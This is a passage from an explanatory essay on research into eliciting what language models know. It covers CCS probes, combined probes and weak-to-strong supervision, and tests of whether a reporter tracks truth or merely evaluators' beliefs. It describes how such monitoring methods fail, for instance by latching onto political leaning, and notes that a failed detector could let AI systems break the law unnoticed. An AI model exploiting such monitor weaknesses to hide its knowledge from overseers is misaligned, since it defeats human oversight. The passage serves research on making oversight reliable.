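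Imbalance can also interfere with the normalization step in CCS, which removes the average difference between versions ending in "true" and those ending in "false". If every solution in the training set is correct, every "true" version is a true statement and every "false" version is a false one. Subtracting the averages therefore removes the difference between truth and falsehood along with the difference between the words. As expected, CCS and PCA did much worse on the math problems when all the training solutions were correct. But they did as well as before, or better, when all the solutions were incorrect, even though the same argument applies. The researchers found this surprising and did not explain it.

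The third test mixed math solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would be confident about the math and uncertain about the opinions. The researchers measured how much of the variation in a method's scores came from the math. This share is 50 percent if math and opinion scores have the same distribution, and close to 100 percent if every opinion gets an intermediate score. It was below 60 percent for every label-free and easy-to-hard method, including some that ranked the math solutions well. CCS mostly separated math from politics, while bootstrapping eventually classified all the politically liberal answers as correct.

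This result counts against Burns's suggestion that confidence on very hard questions could distinguish a model's own beliefs from human opinion. A method may give high-confidence answers because it has found a political outlook, rather than the model's knowledge, and applied it to a question without a correct answer.

### What combining methods achieved

Canavan and colleagues tried two ways of making the methods more reliable. One was to combine label-free training with easy questions. The label-free part was meant to find features prominent in the hard questions, and the easy questions were meant to rule out features unrelated to truth. They trained some probes to reduce both the CCS loss on the hard questions and the errors on labeled number comparisons.

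The other was to combine many probes, in the hope that truth is among the features they find even if it is not the most salient one. The researchers used 128 or 256 probes, either random directions or the directions along which the activations vary most. They weighted each probe by its accuracy on the easy questions or by whether it agreed with the other probes. On the political statements, combinations of the highest-variance directions were the only methods that followed factual correctness more closely than political leaning. The same combinations did not solve the problem with the news comments, and no technique did reliably well on any of the three challenges.

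Combining probes has limits. If most of the probes partly track political leaning, a vote among them will track it more strongly. Weighting the probes by their accuracy on easy questions excludes those that have nothing to do with truth, but it would keep a probe that tracks what evaluators believe, because evaluators also get easy questions right, such as which of two numbers is larger.

The researchers also tried normalizing clusters of activations separately, which Laurito and colleagues had proposed for distractions of this kind. This made no appreciable difference when the distraction was the professor's opinion. The researchers did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, so their results do not show that those would fail in the same way.

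### How close the tests come to evaluator belief

The professor's answer is the feature in these experiments that most resembles evaluator belief. But the prompt stated that answer directly, whereas a reporter that follows B has to work out what evaluators would conclude from the evidence. A model could be influenced by an opinion in its prompt without being inclined to predict opinions nobody has mentioned, so the test may overstate how easily a method would find B.

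In another respect, the test was easier than the real problem. The professor was right only half the time, so a few correct labels would have shown that his opinion was a poor guide. Correct labels on checked questions cannot show this about B, because B agrees with all of them.

In the quirky-model experiments, the labelings agreed throughout training and differed only in the test, as they should, but the rival to truth was an artificial pattern of mistakes. The supervisor in the weak-to-strong experiments had learned a systematic pattern of answers, but it was a small language model rather than a person. The blog posts used human evaluators whose answers were so inaccurate that a method could easily do better. A demanding test would use human evaluators who are right about everything in the training data and predictably wrong about some test questions.

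Researchers could build one from existing materials. For example, they could show evaluators videos of magic tricks and ordinary clips, and ask whether the coin is still in the magician's hand. The training set would contain only clips that the evaluators judged correctly, and the test set would contain the tricks that fooled them. If the model had learned from recordings taken from other angles, it might represent where the coin really was. A reporter for T would then answer correctly on the tricks, while a reporter for B would give the evaluators' wrong answer.

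### From known answers to unknown ones

Even a test like that needs someone who knows where the coin is. Suppose a method matched the truth on every question in a hundred such tests. The results would equally support two hypotheses: that the method always matches the truth, and that it matches the truth on questions whose answers researchers know and what evaluators believe on the rest. Applying the method to questions no one can check is therefore an induction of the kind Goodman described.

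The second hypothesis looks like grue, and entrenchment would count against it, but there is a plausible reason why it could be true. When researchers know an answer, somebody has often written it down, and the model may have been trained on it. That could make truth salient on those questions, while on questions that nobody can answer, the training text contains only what people believe. In Godfrey-Smith's terms, whether people know the answer is a possible confounder, much as having been examined is for grue emeralds.

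A failure of this kind would be hard to notice. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using a label-free method to catch AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. If the method did not work, people might not find out until the failure had caused serious harm.

Researchers can make the induction safer by removing known differences between the test questions and the ones they care about. One such difference is that the answers to the test questions may have appeared in the training text. Burns and colleagues took a first step toward removing it by using AlexNet, an older image classifier, to label pictures for newer models that had learned from images without category labels. The newer models became considerably more accurate than AlexNet, so a student can outperform its supervisor even if it has never seen the right labels.

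For language models, researchers could use questions whose answers aren't known yet but soon will be, such as the results of laboratory experiments now in progress. They would record the reporter's answers and the experts' predictions, then compare both with the results. Suppose there are 500 yes-or-no questions and the experts turn out to be wrong about 100 of them. A reporter that follows the experts' beliefs would get all 100 wrong. One that gets 60 of them right must be using something else, even if it doesn't know every answer. This test is the nearest equivalent to digging up an emerald after t, though it works only for questions whose answers are eventually found.

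The evaluators' mistakes should also be at least as salient to the model in the test as they would be in use. Burns and colleagues suggest having third-graders supervise a strong model, to check whether human supervisors give the same results as small language models. If the model favors the truth only over mistakes it has never encountered, that is weak evidence that it would favor the truth over mistakes that appear throughout its training text.

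Another difference is that experimenters often use the answer key to choose how to apply a method. Canavan and colleagues picked the more accurate of the two possible readings of each label-free probe, as earlier researchers had done with CCS, and chose the layer where CCS worked best on the original math problems. These choices are reasonable when comparing methods, but nobody could make them that way on uncheckable questions. A test better supports an induction to those questions if the researchers fix the layer, the stopping point and the prompt before they look at any answers. Burns and colleagues took a step in this direction by holding back their largest model and about half of the language datasets while developing their methods.

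Finally, the results should follow a stable trend as conditions move toward the ones that matter. On the language datasets, larger students recovered a larger share of the gap, but on the chess puzzles they recovered a smaller share from the same supervisor. Extrapolating from the language results alone would have predicted the wrong trend for chess. Researchers would need to understand what caused the difference to know which trend a new subject will follow, and Burns and colleagues say the field still lacks a good definition of salience.
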